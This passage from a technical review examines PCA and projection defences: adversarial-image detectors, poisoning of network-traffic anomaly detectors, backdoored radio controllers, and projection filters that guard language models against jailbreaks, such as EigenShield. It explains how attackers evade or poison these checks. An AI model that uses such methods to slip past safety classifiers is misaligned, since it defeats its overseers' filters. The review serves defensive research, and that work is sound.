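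This suggests that the detector responds largely to how close an image lies to the decision boundary, rather than how much of it lies in low-variance directions. An attacker could probably defeat it by pushing further past the boundary, which the Carlini–Wagner attack can do by changing a single setting. Gupte and colleagues did not try this, but they expect an attacker who knows about the defence could get around it.

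*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) describes a related detector that makes several copies of an image, perturbs the least variable components of each, and raises an alarm if the classifier gives any copy a different label. It likely has the same weakness, because copies of an adversarial image well past the decision boundary would keep that image's label.

### Reconstruction with neural networks

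An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input, usually through a more compact representation. PCA does the same, with U_kᵀx as the compact representation and U_kU_kᵀx as the reconstruction. But an autoencoder can learn a curved surface instead of a flat subspace.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) defends image classifiers by using autoencoders in both of the ways that a defender can use PCA. It first rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It then replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction and passes that to the classifier, which needs no retraining. The first step is meant to catch large perturbations, which should leave a large reconstruction error, and the second is meant to remove small ones.

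A medium-sized perturbation might evade both, so they added another detector for CIFAR-10. It runs the classifier on the image and on its reconstruction, and rejects the image if the class probabilities differ too much. They set the thresholds using only clean images, so the method doesn't depend on any particular attack.

MagNet did very well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. The L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. With MagNet, the system either rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the attacked images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier made about 40% more mistakes.

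*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against attackers who are unaware of the defence but minimise the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

Meng and Chen showed that a white-box attacker with access to the autoencoder could fool the classifier on essentially every image. They proposed a form of secrecy borrowed from cryptography, in which the defender trains many different autoencoders and picks one at random for each input. An attacker who knows everything except the parameters then cannot tell which autoencoder to fool. With eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 81%.

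That figure follows almost entirely from how the attack was built. Each adversarial example targeted one of the eight autoencoders. It nearly always succeeded if the defender picked that one, and failed about 92% of the time otherwise. The defender picks a different one seven eighths of the time, and seven eighths of 92% is about 81%. The test therefore shows that an example built to fool one autoencoder rarely fools another, but it doesn't show that fooling all eight is hard.

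Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried fooling all of them. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for an image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′).

Carlini and Wagner added one term to their usual attack. The penalty ℓ_c now covers the classifier's outputs on all the reconstructions. The new term ℓ_d sums the amount by which each detector's score exceeds its threshold, so it is zero once the image passes every detector. They also gave their own detectors a stricter threshold than the defender's, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to leave a safety margin.

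They then tried the resulting images on a separately trained MagNet whose parameters they had not used, which matched the knowledge Meng and Chen had allowed an attacker. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The defence did force somewhat larger changes to the images, with the average L2 perturbation rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

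Learned reconstruction also has a weakness that PCA projection does not: a neural network can move two inputs further apart, and an attacker can exploit that. Carlini and Wagner found this in APE-GAN, a defence that resembles MagNet's second step but uses a generative network to clean up each image. Their attack caused this network to move the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

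### Combining several detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected that attackers would beat any single detector, and suggested combining several. Each detector forces the attacker to make the image a little more conspicuous, so enough of them together might force a visible change. As some evidence for this, they found that the average L2 perturbation rose from 0.43 to 1.38 when they made adversarial images match the typical spread of the classifier's class probabilities.

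*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) tested a combination of three detectors by different teams on CIFAR-10. The first was a classifier trained to recognise adversarial images, the second was a classifier trained to do so from the network's inner layers, and the third used a density measure on the last hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. An attack on the whole system still succeeded, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small to see.

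Adding a weak detector to a strong one added almost no protection, because images that fooled the strong one usually fooled the weak one too. Images built to fool the classifier-based detector also fooled the density detector 96% of the time, and those built to fool the inner-layer detector fooled the density detector 92% of the time. Attacks transferred in the other direction only around 20% of the time.

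None of the three used PCA. But when PCA detectors differ only in how many components they retain, a perturbation inside the smallest retained subspace also lies inside all the larger ones, so it passes every check.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect these failures, whichever statistic a detector uses. He proves that anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can turn it into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

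Call a system with a detector robust at distance ε on an input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either rejects it or still gives the right class. The new classifier receives an input x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector accepts it, output the class that the system gives.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all the points within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and output the class of that point.

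The search always finds a point within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, because the original x is one. Any point it finds is within ε of x, since both are within ε/2 of x′. The system is robust at distance ε and has accepted the point, so the class it assigns must be right.

The same reasoning appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse. A defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector for distance ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the time the searches take.

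The construction cannot produce a practical classifier, because searching every point near an image is infeasible for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the existence of even such a slow classifier would be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data and the evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data, not computing power. If a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any known one, then either the detector is a breakthrough or the claim is mistaken.

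Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best available at the time. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on photographs implied a classifier with at least 76% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 5/255, while the best Tramèr could find had 30%. Most of the 14 papers tested only against fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

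Detectors with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier had 39% accuracy against L-infinity attacks of size 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector had 37% against attacks twice that size. The advantage of detection is therefore about a factor of two in attack size.

Limits on classifiers carry over to detectors as well. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, the theorem implies that no detector can be either, once the attacks are twice as large. (Tramèr's paper has "half" here, but the theorem supports only "twice".)

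The proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover every kind of attack. Tramèr's example of an attack it misses is the adversarial patch, a small sticker-like region that the attacker can fill with anything. The equivalence also seems specific to classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the model's output with extra computation.

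### Novelty detection and heavy compression

PCA has helped a detector against white-box attacks in one setting, novelty detection. A novelty detector is trained on examples of a single class, such as images of the digit 8, and has to flag anything else. It usually does this with an autoencoder, which reconstructs an 8 well and other digits badly. The detector is meant to flag unfamiliar objects rather than signs of tampering, and the attacker tries to make it mistake unfamiliar objects for familiar ones or the reverse.

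Undefended novelty detectors are very vulnerable to attack. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, tested an attack that raises the reconstruction error of familiar images and lowers that of unfamiliar ones. On MNIST, it reduced the AUROC of a standard autoencoder from 0.964 to 0.051, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Under attack, familiar images usually had higher reconstruction errors than unfamiliar ones.

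The PrincipaLS defence applies PCA to an autoencoder's compact representation, a small grid with hundreds of numbers at each position. It first keeps one principal component of those numbers, which leaves one value per position, and then keeps eight components of the resulting grid. The network rebuilds the image from those eight coordinates, along with averages and components that it learned in training and that an attacker cannot alter.

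Compression this severe would ruin most classifiers, which need enough information to tell all their classes apart. Lo and colleagues argue that a novelty detector can tolerate it because it has to retain only what describes the familiar class. Losing everything else is an advantage, because the detector relies on reconstructing unfamiliar images poorly. If the network turns every input into something like an 8, a 3 will differ greatly from its reconstruction and the detector will flag it.

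The table compares AUROC under projected gradient descent. PrincipaLS includes adversarial training, so the fair comparison is with adversarial training alone.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | PrincipaLS, clean | PrincipaLS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.973 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.909 | 0.613 |
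| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.577 | 0.246 |
| Industrial defects (MVTec-AD) | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.638 | 0.243 |

On the two simple datasets, PrincipaLS roughly doubled the AUROC under attack and slightly improved it on clean images. It also beat six other defences under this attack on every dataset tested, and the gain held for seven novelty detectors.

The attacks were reasonably strong, because they followed exact gradients through the whole system, including the PCA steps, and directly targeted the reconstruction error that the detector uses. Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks designed around PrincipaLS, one to make the compression change as little as possible and the other to push the compressed representation away from its clean value. Neither did better than the ordinary attack, but both were devised by the defence's own designers.

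The results are consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which implies that robust detection is hard but doesn't rule out compression improving it. They depend heavily on the data. On photographs and industrial images, the AUROC under attack was about 0.25, well below guessing, so an attacker could still make unfamiliar images look more familiar to the detector than familiar ones. Even without an attack, the undefended detector was hardly better than guessing on CIFAR-10. A few components can describe the digit 8, but photographs of dogs vary far too much for that, and the inputs a defender counts as ordinary for a safety classifier are likely to vary even more.

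## Corrupting the data from which the components are computed

The attacks described so far leave the retained subspace unchanged, but an attacker can also shift it by poisoning the data used to compute it. Many defenders refit their detectors regularly because ordinary inputs change over time, and some of the new data may come from the people the detector is supposed to catch. By planting the right inputs, an attacker can turn the subspace towards a planned attack, so that the attack leaves little reconstruction error and can easily evade detection. Researchers developed this method on network traffic years before anyone tried PCA against adversarial images.

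### Finding anomalies in network traffic

An internet backbone consists of hubs joined by links. The traffic that enters at one hub and leaves at another is a flow, and each link carries many flows. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a target with traffic, which causes a surge in one flow. Operators usually count traffic by link, and the surge may hardly show on any single link.

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), applied PCA to the traffic on all of a network's links together. Each data point covered ten minutes and had 41 or 49 numbers, one for each link. Three or four components held the vast majority of the variance, partly because traffic everywhere follows the same daily rhythm. They kept four components and raised an alarm when the squared reconstruction error passed a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

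In one week of traffic from Sprint's European network, the method found all nine large anomalies, with one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. In another week it found seven of eleven with no false alarms. On Abilene, a network used mainly by American universities, it found five of six with ten false alarms in 1,002.

Like any detector based on reconstruction error, this one misses a surge that lies entirely inside the retained subspace, but it is certain to catch any other surge that is large enough. Let θ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction in which a surge moves the link measurements, and let f be the size of the surge. With P for the projection and τ for the threshold on the reconstruction error, detection is certain if

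f > 2τ / ‖θ − Pθ‖₂.

The surge adds a component of size f‖θ − Pθ‖₂ outside the subspace, and this size is more than 2τ. Normal traffic has an error of at most τ, so it can cancel at most τ of the surge's component, leaving more than τ. If the subspace turns so that ‖θ − Pθ‖₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a surge has to be four times as large for detection to be guaranteed.

Lakhina and colleagues point out that surges are harder to detect in flows that already vary a lot, because the top components tend to line up with those flows. An attacker can deliberately make a quiet flow more variable so that surges in it become harder to detect.

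### Why a few points can turn a component

PCA is easy to distort because variance is calculated from squared deviations from the average. One deviation of 15 therefore counts as much as 225 deviations of 1.

Suppose there are 100 ordinary inputs, 25 at each of the points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their average is zero and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The squared first coordinates sum to 400 and the squared second coordinates to 100, so the first principal component runs along the first axis. If the defender keeps only that component, every ordinary input has a reconstruction error of 1, and an attack at (2, 15) has one of 15.

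Now the attacker replaces one input at (2, 1) with (2, 15), and one at (2, −1) with (2, −15). The average stays at zero and the first total stays at 400, but the second total becomes

98 + 2 × 15² = 548.

The first component rotates 90 degrees to the second axis, although 98 of the 100 inputs are unchanged. The attack at (2, 15) now has a reconstruction error of 2, the same as every ordinary input. A projection defence refitted on these data would also be weakened, because it would keep changes along the second axis and discard the first coordinate, which the classifier may need.

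Points this extreme would be easy to spot by eye, but an attacker can use less extreme ones because the subspace needs to rotate only part of the way.

### Poisoning the traffic detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this kind of corruption on Abilene traffic. Their detector kept four components and was fitted to the previous week's data. The attacker controls one hub and plans a denial-of-service attack along one flow. In the week before, the attacker sends useless traffic, known as chaff, along the same flow. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's.

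The attacker also has to decide when to send the chaff. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compares attackers with different amounts of information:

- An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount at random times.
- A locally informed attacker watches the traffic entering at the compromised hub, and adds chaff only when it is above average. The further above average the traffic is, the more chaff the attacker adds.
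- A globally informed attacker sees every link, knows the future traffic and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in reality, but it gives an idea of the limits of the method.

The locally informed strategy works well because variance is computed from squared deviations. If we ignore the small shift in the average, adding a to a measurement that is already x above average raises its squared deviation by 2ax + a². Adding five units to a measurement at the average raises its squared deviation by 25, but adding five units to a measurement 10 above the average raises it by 125.

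In a simplified version of the problem, Nelson found that the globally informed attacker's best strategy was to put all the chaff along the target flow, rather than, for example, to poison a large flow that shares some links with it. An attacker with only local information can therefore follow much the same plan.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the test attacks. The miss rate doubled when the locally informed attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 4%, and reached 24% with a 10% increase. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later account by the same group, reports a miss rate of 28% for the same 10% increase, up from 3.67% on clean data. Keeping more components did not protect the detector.

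An attacker can be less conspicuous by starting with a little chaff and increasing the amount every week, which is known as the "Boiling Frog" attack. The defender removes everything the current detector flags before fitting the next one, but some of the chaff gets through and turns the subspace slightly, so the next detector flags less of it. Rubinstein and colleagues report that increasing the volume by 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Slower schedules took many weeks to reach the same chance but were harder to notice.

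The defender's weekly cleaning does not solve the problem, because the detector that does the cleaning has itself learned from poisoned data.

### Robust PCA

The same group published a defence called ANTIDOTE in 2009. It replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the data from their median. In the example with 100 inputs, the attacker's changes to two points leave the MAD at 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so a defender who compared the axes by MAD would correctly keep the first.

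No simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with an algorithm called PCA-GRID. The algorithm starts with one direction and tries a range of angles between it and each axis in turn, keeping the best and narrowing the range as it goes. It then removes that direction from the data and searches for the next. ANTIDOTE centres the data on the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, rather than on the mean, because planted points can drag the mean away.

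ANTIDOTE also changes the threshold formula. The original formula assumes roughly normal data, but the reconstruction errors had far more large values than a normal distribution would produce. With the robust subspace, the original formula set the threshold so low that it would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its parameters from medians.

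On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than ordinary PCA, but Nelson describes the increase in missed attacks and false alarms as insignificant. With 10% chaff, ordinary PCA became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse and gave better protection on nearly all of the network's 144 flows. Ordinary PCA approached random guessing at moderate levels of chaff.

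Robust PCA helped even without poisoning. On clean data, the ordinary components lay so close to the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles that an attacker could have hidden an attack there without poisoning the data first. The robust components left a large error on almost every flow.

These results are good, but the attacks were all designed to raise variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. An attacker must control half the data points to move the MAD arbitrarily far, but this guarantee assumes that the attacker can alter only some of the points. Here each point is a five-minute interval, and someone with a compromised hub can add a little traffic to any of them. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would probably spread moderate amounts of chaff over many intervals.

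According to Steunou and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2020) worked out how an attacker should change a dataset to push the fitted subspace as far as possible from the clean one, including when the attacker can alter all of the data. Awasthi and colleagues (2020) looked for low-dimensional representations that stay as stable as possible under bounded perturbations, and found algorithms with provable guarantees; sparse PCA is a special case of their formulation. This theoretical work establishes how well one can recover a subspace, but not how robust a classifier or detector built on that subspace would be.

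### Backdoored radio controllers

Another study shows how contamination affects a projection defence. Operators of some mobile networks can buy control software from outside vendors, and a dishonest vendor could sell a controller with a backdoor. The controller behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its measurements, and then takes actions that damage the service.

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) put a projection in front of such a controller without retraining it. Each input has 160 numbers, made up of eight measurements, such as signal strength and data rate, at each of 20 time steps. They fitted 20 components to 2,048 trusted inputs and tested four ways of planting a backdoor. They measured recovery, the share of lost performance that the projection restored.

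They first confined every trigger to directions outside the retained subspace. Recovery was 100% for all four attacks, as follows from the algebra. It was also 100% when they fitted the components to data in which 10% of the inputs were contaminated. This is more surprising, because the clean and contaminated subspaces were about 79 degrees apart on average. The contaminated subspace therefore lay mostly in directions that the clean one discards, and the geometry does not guarantee that projecting onto it would remove the same triggers.

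They then let the triggers change the measurements freely. The table gives the share of each trigger's length that lay outside the clean subspace and the share that remains after projection. The second share follows from the first by Pythagoras' theorem.

| Attack | Outside the subspace | Left after projection | Recovery, clean fit | Recovery, 10% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | about 17% | 99.9% | 0% |
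| SleeperNets | 67.4% | about 74% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | about 89% | 0% | 33.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | about 93% | 0% | 0% |

Even with clean data, projection failed on three of the four attacks. (Another table in the paper gives 22.1% for SleeperNets, which is still a failure.) Reconstruction error detected these three attacks little better than guessing, and for TrojDRL it was often lower with the trigger than without it.

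The defence's one success, against the BadRL trigger, disappeared when the data were contaminated. Uddin and colleagues explain that the trigger's directions had enough variance in the contaminated data to enter the retained subspace. This does not explain why contamination helped the defence against Q-Incept. The subspace holds only 20 directions, so perhaps the new ones displaced some that the Q-Incept trigger relied on.

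An autoencoder trained on clean data did much better, with recovery of 94% to 100% on all four attacks. However, none of the triggers had been designed to evade it, and attackers who took autoencoders into account defeated MagNet, an autoencoder-based defence, almost every time.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether projection degrades performance. The controller chose between a normal action and a harmful one, and the harmful one was never correct. A defence that replaced every input with the average input would probably have scored just as well, provided the controller took the normal action on it. With that defence, a classifier could not tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, because it would receive the same input every time.

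### Filters that learn from their users

Any filter that refits its components on user traffic is vulnerable to this kind of attack. The attacker can plant inputs as an ordinary user, and nobody has to mislabel them because PCA ignores labels. The planted inputs can be harmless, as long as they vary in the direction that the later attack will use.

The simplest protection is to fit the components on data that users cannot influence, as Uddin and colleagues did with their trusted inputs. But the filter then gradually goes out of date and starts flagging new but harmless behaviour. A compromise is to keep all the old data and add new data to it. Huang and colleagues report that when a simpler detector, which flags anything too far from the average, is trained this way, the number of points an attacker must plant grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the average. But such a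 detector also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes as it accumulates data.

A defender can also test new data before training on it. The group did this with SpamBayes, a spam filter that attackers could make unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages. They trained the filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse on a set of labelled emails. The test caught every message in the attack they tried. The share of legitimate email classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%. Testing messages one at a time would probably work less well against a Boiling Frog attack, in which no single input has much effect.

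For a PCA filter, testing the subspace makes more sense. After each refit, the defender can measure how much of each attack in a known set still lies outside the retained subspace. The defender should compare the results with those for a much older, trusted fit, since a gradual attack is designed to make each week look much like the last. This test only covers attacks the defender already knows about.

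Robust PCA is worth using, but it limits the influence of any small group, including honest ones. If a few users start doing something unusual but legitimate, a robust fit may leave their behaviour outside the subspace, and the filter will keep flagging them until many others do the same.

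## Projection defences for language models

An attacker can directly change the pixels an image classifier receives, but an outside attacker can change only the words given to a language model. Researchers therefore apply projection to the vectors the model computes from those words. These can be embeddings, which represent the text as it enters the network, or the activations of a later layer. As with images, the argument is that discarding the low-variance directions should hurt the attacker more than the classifier.

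### What changes when the input is text

Let h(t) be the vector that a model computes for a text t, and let P be the projection onto the retained subspace. A projected classifier bases its decision on Ph(t). To evade it, the attacker needs another text t′ that still gets the harmful answer but whose projected vector Ph(t′) falls on the harmless side of the decision boundary. Someone attacking an image classifier can choose the perturbation freely and put all of it inside the retained subspace. Someone attacking a language model can choose only the words, and the perturbation h(t′) − h(t) depends on how the model processes them.

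Restricting the attacker to words protects a projection defence less than one might expect. The classifier ignores the part of the perturbation outside the retained subspace, so that part can be large. Only the part inside has to be large enough and point in the right direction. The restriction hinders the attacker more against a detector that uses reconstruction error, because the attacker must then also keep the outside part small.

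An attacker who edits text also isn't limited to small changes in h(t). The robustness certificate for a projected linear classifier covers every vector within a certain distance of h(t), but replacing one word may move the vector further than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attacker can also choose from about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

A defender can put the projection in front of a classifier, as with images, or inside the language model that the classifier would otherwise guard. In the second case, the model writes its answers from the projected vectors, so the projection affects every answer and may make answers to harmless requests worse.

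### A learned subspace for text classifiers

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried the first arrangement on BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) to classify text. BERT summarises each text in one vector, and a linear classifier uses that vector to assign the class.

Zheng and colleagues ran PCA on the summary vectors of ordinary texts, and separately on the changes that attacks made to those vectors. Each set took up only a few dimensions, while the vectors of the attacked texts took up more. They conclude that the ordinary vectors and the changes lie in different subspaces with little overlap. This is a reasonable inference, because changes along the same few directions would not have increased the number of dimensions. The evidence is indirect, though, and measuring the angle between the subspaces would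 provide stronger support.

Plain projection onto the top components already made the classifier more robust. The full defence learns the subspace during training instead. One linear layer compresses the vector to a few numbers and another expands it again. The training objective has three parts:

- adversarial training on perturbed texts;
- a reconstruction penalty, which keeps the expanded vector close to the original;
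- an independence penalty, which discourages any statistical relationship between the part of the vector that the layers keep and the part that they discard.

The main test used TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 5.3% to 78.6%, and clean accuracy went from 92.1% to 92.3%. On AG News, where the task is to classify articles by topic, accuracy under attack rose from 14.7% to 49.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.8%, which means about 17% more mistakes.

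These gains are much larger than those projection achieved on images, but some of them come from adversarial training. The table separates out its contribution, using accuracy under TextFooler. SST-2 is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training and projection layers | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
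| Projection layers and independence penalty | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| All of these | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |

(The paper's main results give 46.3% for the last figure, so someone may have swapped two digits.)

Projection with the independence penalty beat adversarial training on all three datasets, and combining them worked better still. This is an exception to the poor record of adding other defences to adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the projection layers, but their experiment doesn't support that. The independence penalty acts on the layers, so removing the layers also removes the penalty. Adding only the layers to adversarial training gained 6.6 points on IMDB and 4.1 on AG News, but lost 2.9 on SST-2. Most of the benefit appeared only when the penalty was added too.

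Accuracy and robustness both peaked with 5 to 10 dimensions. So few were probably enough because fine-tuning had already sorted the vectors by class. If fine-tuning moves positive reviews to one place and negative reviews to another, the difference between the classes becomes the main source of variance, and the top component separates them. PCA doesn't use the labels, but the network that produced the vectors had learned from them. A general-purpose language model has to represent many distinctions, so there is less reason to expect its top components to separate harmful text from harmless text.

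TextFooler is a fairer test than many in this field because it queries the defended classifier and uses the outputs to choose its word substitutions. Against the full defence on IMDB, it needed an average of 2,674 queries per review, up from 702. But TextFooler only swaps in synonyms, whereas someone trying to get a harmful request past a filter can rewrite all of it. The gains also varied by task. In judging whether two questions meant the same thing, the defended classifier kept 34.1% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 47.2% for a rival method.

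### Removing the leading component instead

In *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used nearly the opposite method, PURE, which removes the strongest principal component and keeps the rest. It also made BERT more robust.

PURE works on one text at a time. The model's last layer produces a vector for each token, and these form the rows of a matrix X. PURE finds the direction v₁ along which the rows have the greatest total squared length, and subtracts the part of every row that lies along it:

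X − Xv₁v₁ᵀ.

The model then combines the remaining vectors and classifies the text. Developers fine-tune the whole network with this step in place, using no adversarial examples.

Removing the strongest principal component raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attack from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy under attack rose from 25.3% to 67.9%. The small drop in clean accuracy on SST-2 suggests that the strongest component did not carry most of the useful signal.

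Part of the explanation is that PURE, unlike the PCA in the earlier defences, finds the "strongest component" without first subtracting the average. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). PURE would remove the first axis, which has the greatest total squared length and holds what the tokens have in common. This leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference between the tokens survives. Ordinary PCA would subtract the average, (10, 0), and then rank the second axis first. PURE therefore removes mostly what the tokens of a text share, while Zheng and colleagues kept the directions in which whole texts differ.

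Wang and colleagues also point out that very common words, such as "the", tend to align with the top components of language model vectors. A direction can therefore have high variance because of word frequency but give a classifier little information about the text's meaning.

Fine-tuning also matters because a network trained with the removal in place can learn to put the useful information into the remaining directions. So the two experiments don't contradict each other, but they show that the location of the useful signal depends on the layer, the training and how the defender computes the components. A defender can't assume that the top components of a language model hold what a safety classifier needs.

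In BERT and similar models, removing more than one component with PURE sharply lowered clean accuracy. PURE was also less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. On SST-2, removing one component raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2%, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots.

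Some of PURE's robustness may also come from randomness. To save time, it estimates v₁ with a randomised algorithm. On a paraphrase task, the randomised version kept 17.2% accuracy under TextFooler, while a version that calculated v₁ exactly kept only 3.9%, hardly better than the 2.3% of ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictable results make attacks harder to craft. Attackers have defeated random defences for images by averaging over many runs, and the same might work here.

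### How EigenShield chooses its subspace

*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) puts a projection inside the language model to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts or images that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. It filters the embeddings and passes the result to the model, which needs no retraining. Darabi and colleagues describe it as requiring no model access, but only someone who runs the model can replace its embeddings, so a customer who sends text to a commercial service could not add it.

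The earlier defences chose the number of components by retained variance or by trial and error. EigenShield uses random matrix theory, which predicts what the variances would look like if the data were pure noise. Suppose we have n embeddings with p numbers each, and every direction truly has the same variance σ². With a limited sample, some directions will appear more variable than others by chance. When n and p are both large, the measured variances fall between

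σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)², where c = p/n.

With 3,072 embeddings of 768 numbers, c is 0.25 and the measured variances range from 0.25σ² to 2.25σ². The largest is nine times the smallest, even though the data has no structure. A component with a measured variance above 2.25σ² probably reflects real structure.

The spiked covariance model adds a few such real directions, or spikes, to the noise:

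Σ = σ²I + θ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + θ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and θᵢ is the extra variance along vᵢ. EigenShield treats components above the noise range as candidates for the retained subspace.

It then scores the candidates for stability. An extended version, *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025), gives the details for vision-language models, which take both images and text. For each candidate direction, a small neural network reconstructs an image's features from its position along that direction alone. The defender repeats this on ten splits of the data and gives the direction a good score if the reconstruction quality hardly changes between them. EigenShield accepts the best-scoring 75% of the candidates.

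The score has two weaknesses. It measures consistency, so a direction that reconstructs the features equally badly every time gets a good score. It also uses no attacks or labels, although Darabi and colleagues describe the chosen directions as robust to adversarial perturbations. They call the retained subspace "causal" but concede that they don't mean this in the usual sense, which would require testing the effect of intervening on those directions.

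The scores may also have little influence on the final filter. EigenShield sets a threshold at the lowest variance among the accepted directions, and for each new input it keeps every direction with a variance above that. Suppose the candidates have variances of 10, 8, 5 and 4, and the score rejects only the second. The threshold is 4, so the filter still keeps a direction with a variance of 8. In a simulation by Darabi and colleagues, stability scores beat selection by variance alone, but the filter itself selects directions by variance when it processes a new input.

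Because EigenShield recomputes the directions for each input, the attacker's text or image helps determine what the filter keeps. This resembles the poisoning of the network traffic detector.

### What the theory guarantees

Darabi and colleagues offer theorems in support of the method. One concludes that the estimated subspace converges to the true one as n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. That is too strong. In the standard theory of the spiked model, with σ² = 1, the squared cosine of the angle between a true spike and its estimate approaches

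(1 − c/θ²) / (1 + c/θ).

For c = 0.25 and θ = 2.5, which satisfy the theorem's condition on spike strength, this is about 0.87, or an angle of 21 degrees. The estimate becomes exact only if the number of embeddings grows much faster than their dimension. A defender with plenty of data could get close enough for practical purposes, so this error matters less than the other theorems' assumptions.

EigenShield's theorem on removing attacks assumes that the perturbation is perpendicular to the retained subspace. Projecting onto any subspace removes a perturbation perpendicular to it, however the defender chose the directions. Whether EigenShield works in practice depends on whether real jailbreaks are perpendicular to the retained subspace, which Darabi and colleagues assume but do not measure.

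The paper simulates what happens when this assumption is false. Without the filter, 80% of the simulated attacks succeeded. The table shows the success rate with the filter for three angles between the retained subspace and the subspace of the attacks. The third column gives the cosine of each angle, which is the share of a perturbation's length that remains after projection if the perturbation lies at that angle.

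| Angle | Attack success with the filter | Share of the perturbation left |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 5% | 0% |
| 60° | 20% | 50% |
| 30° | 45% | 87% |

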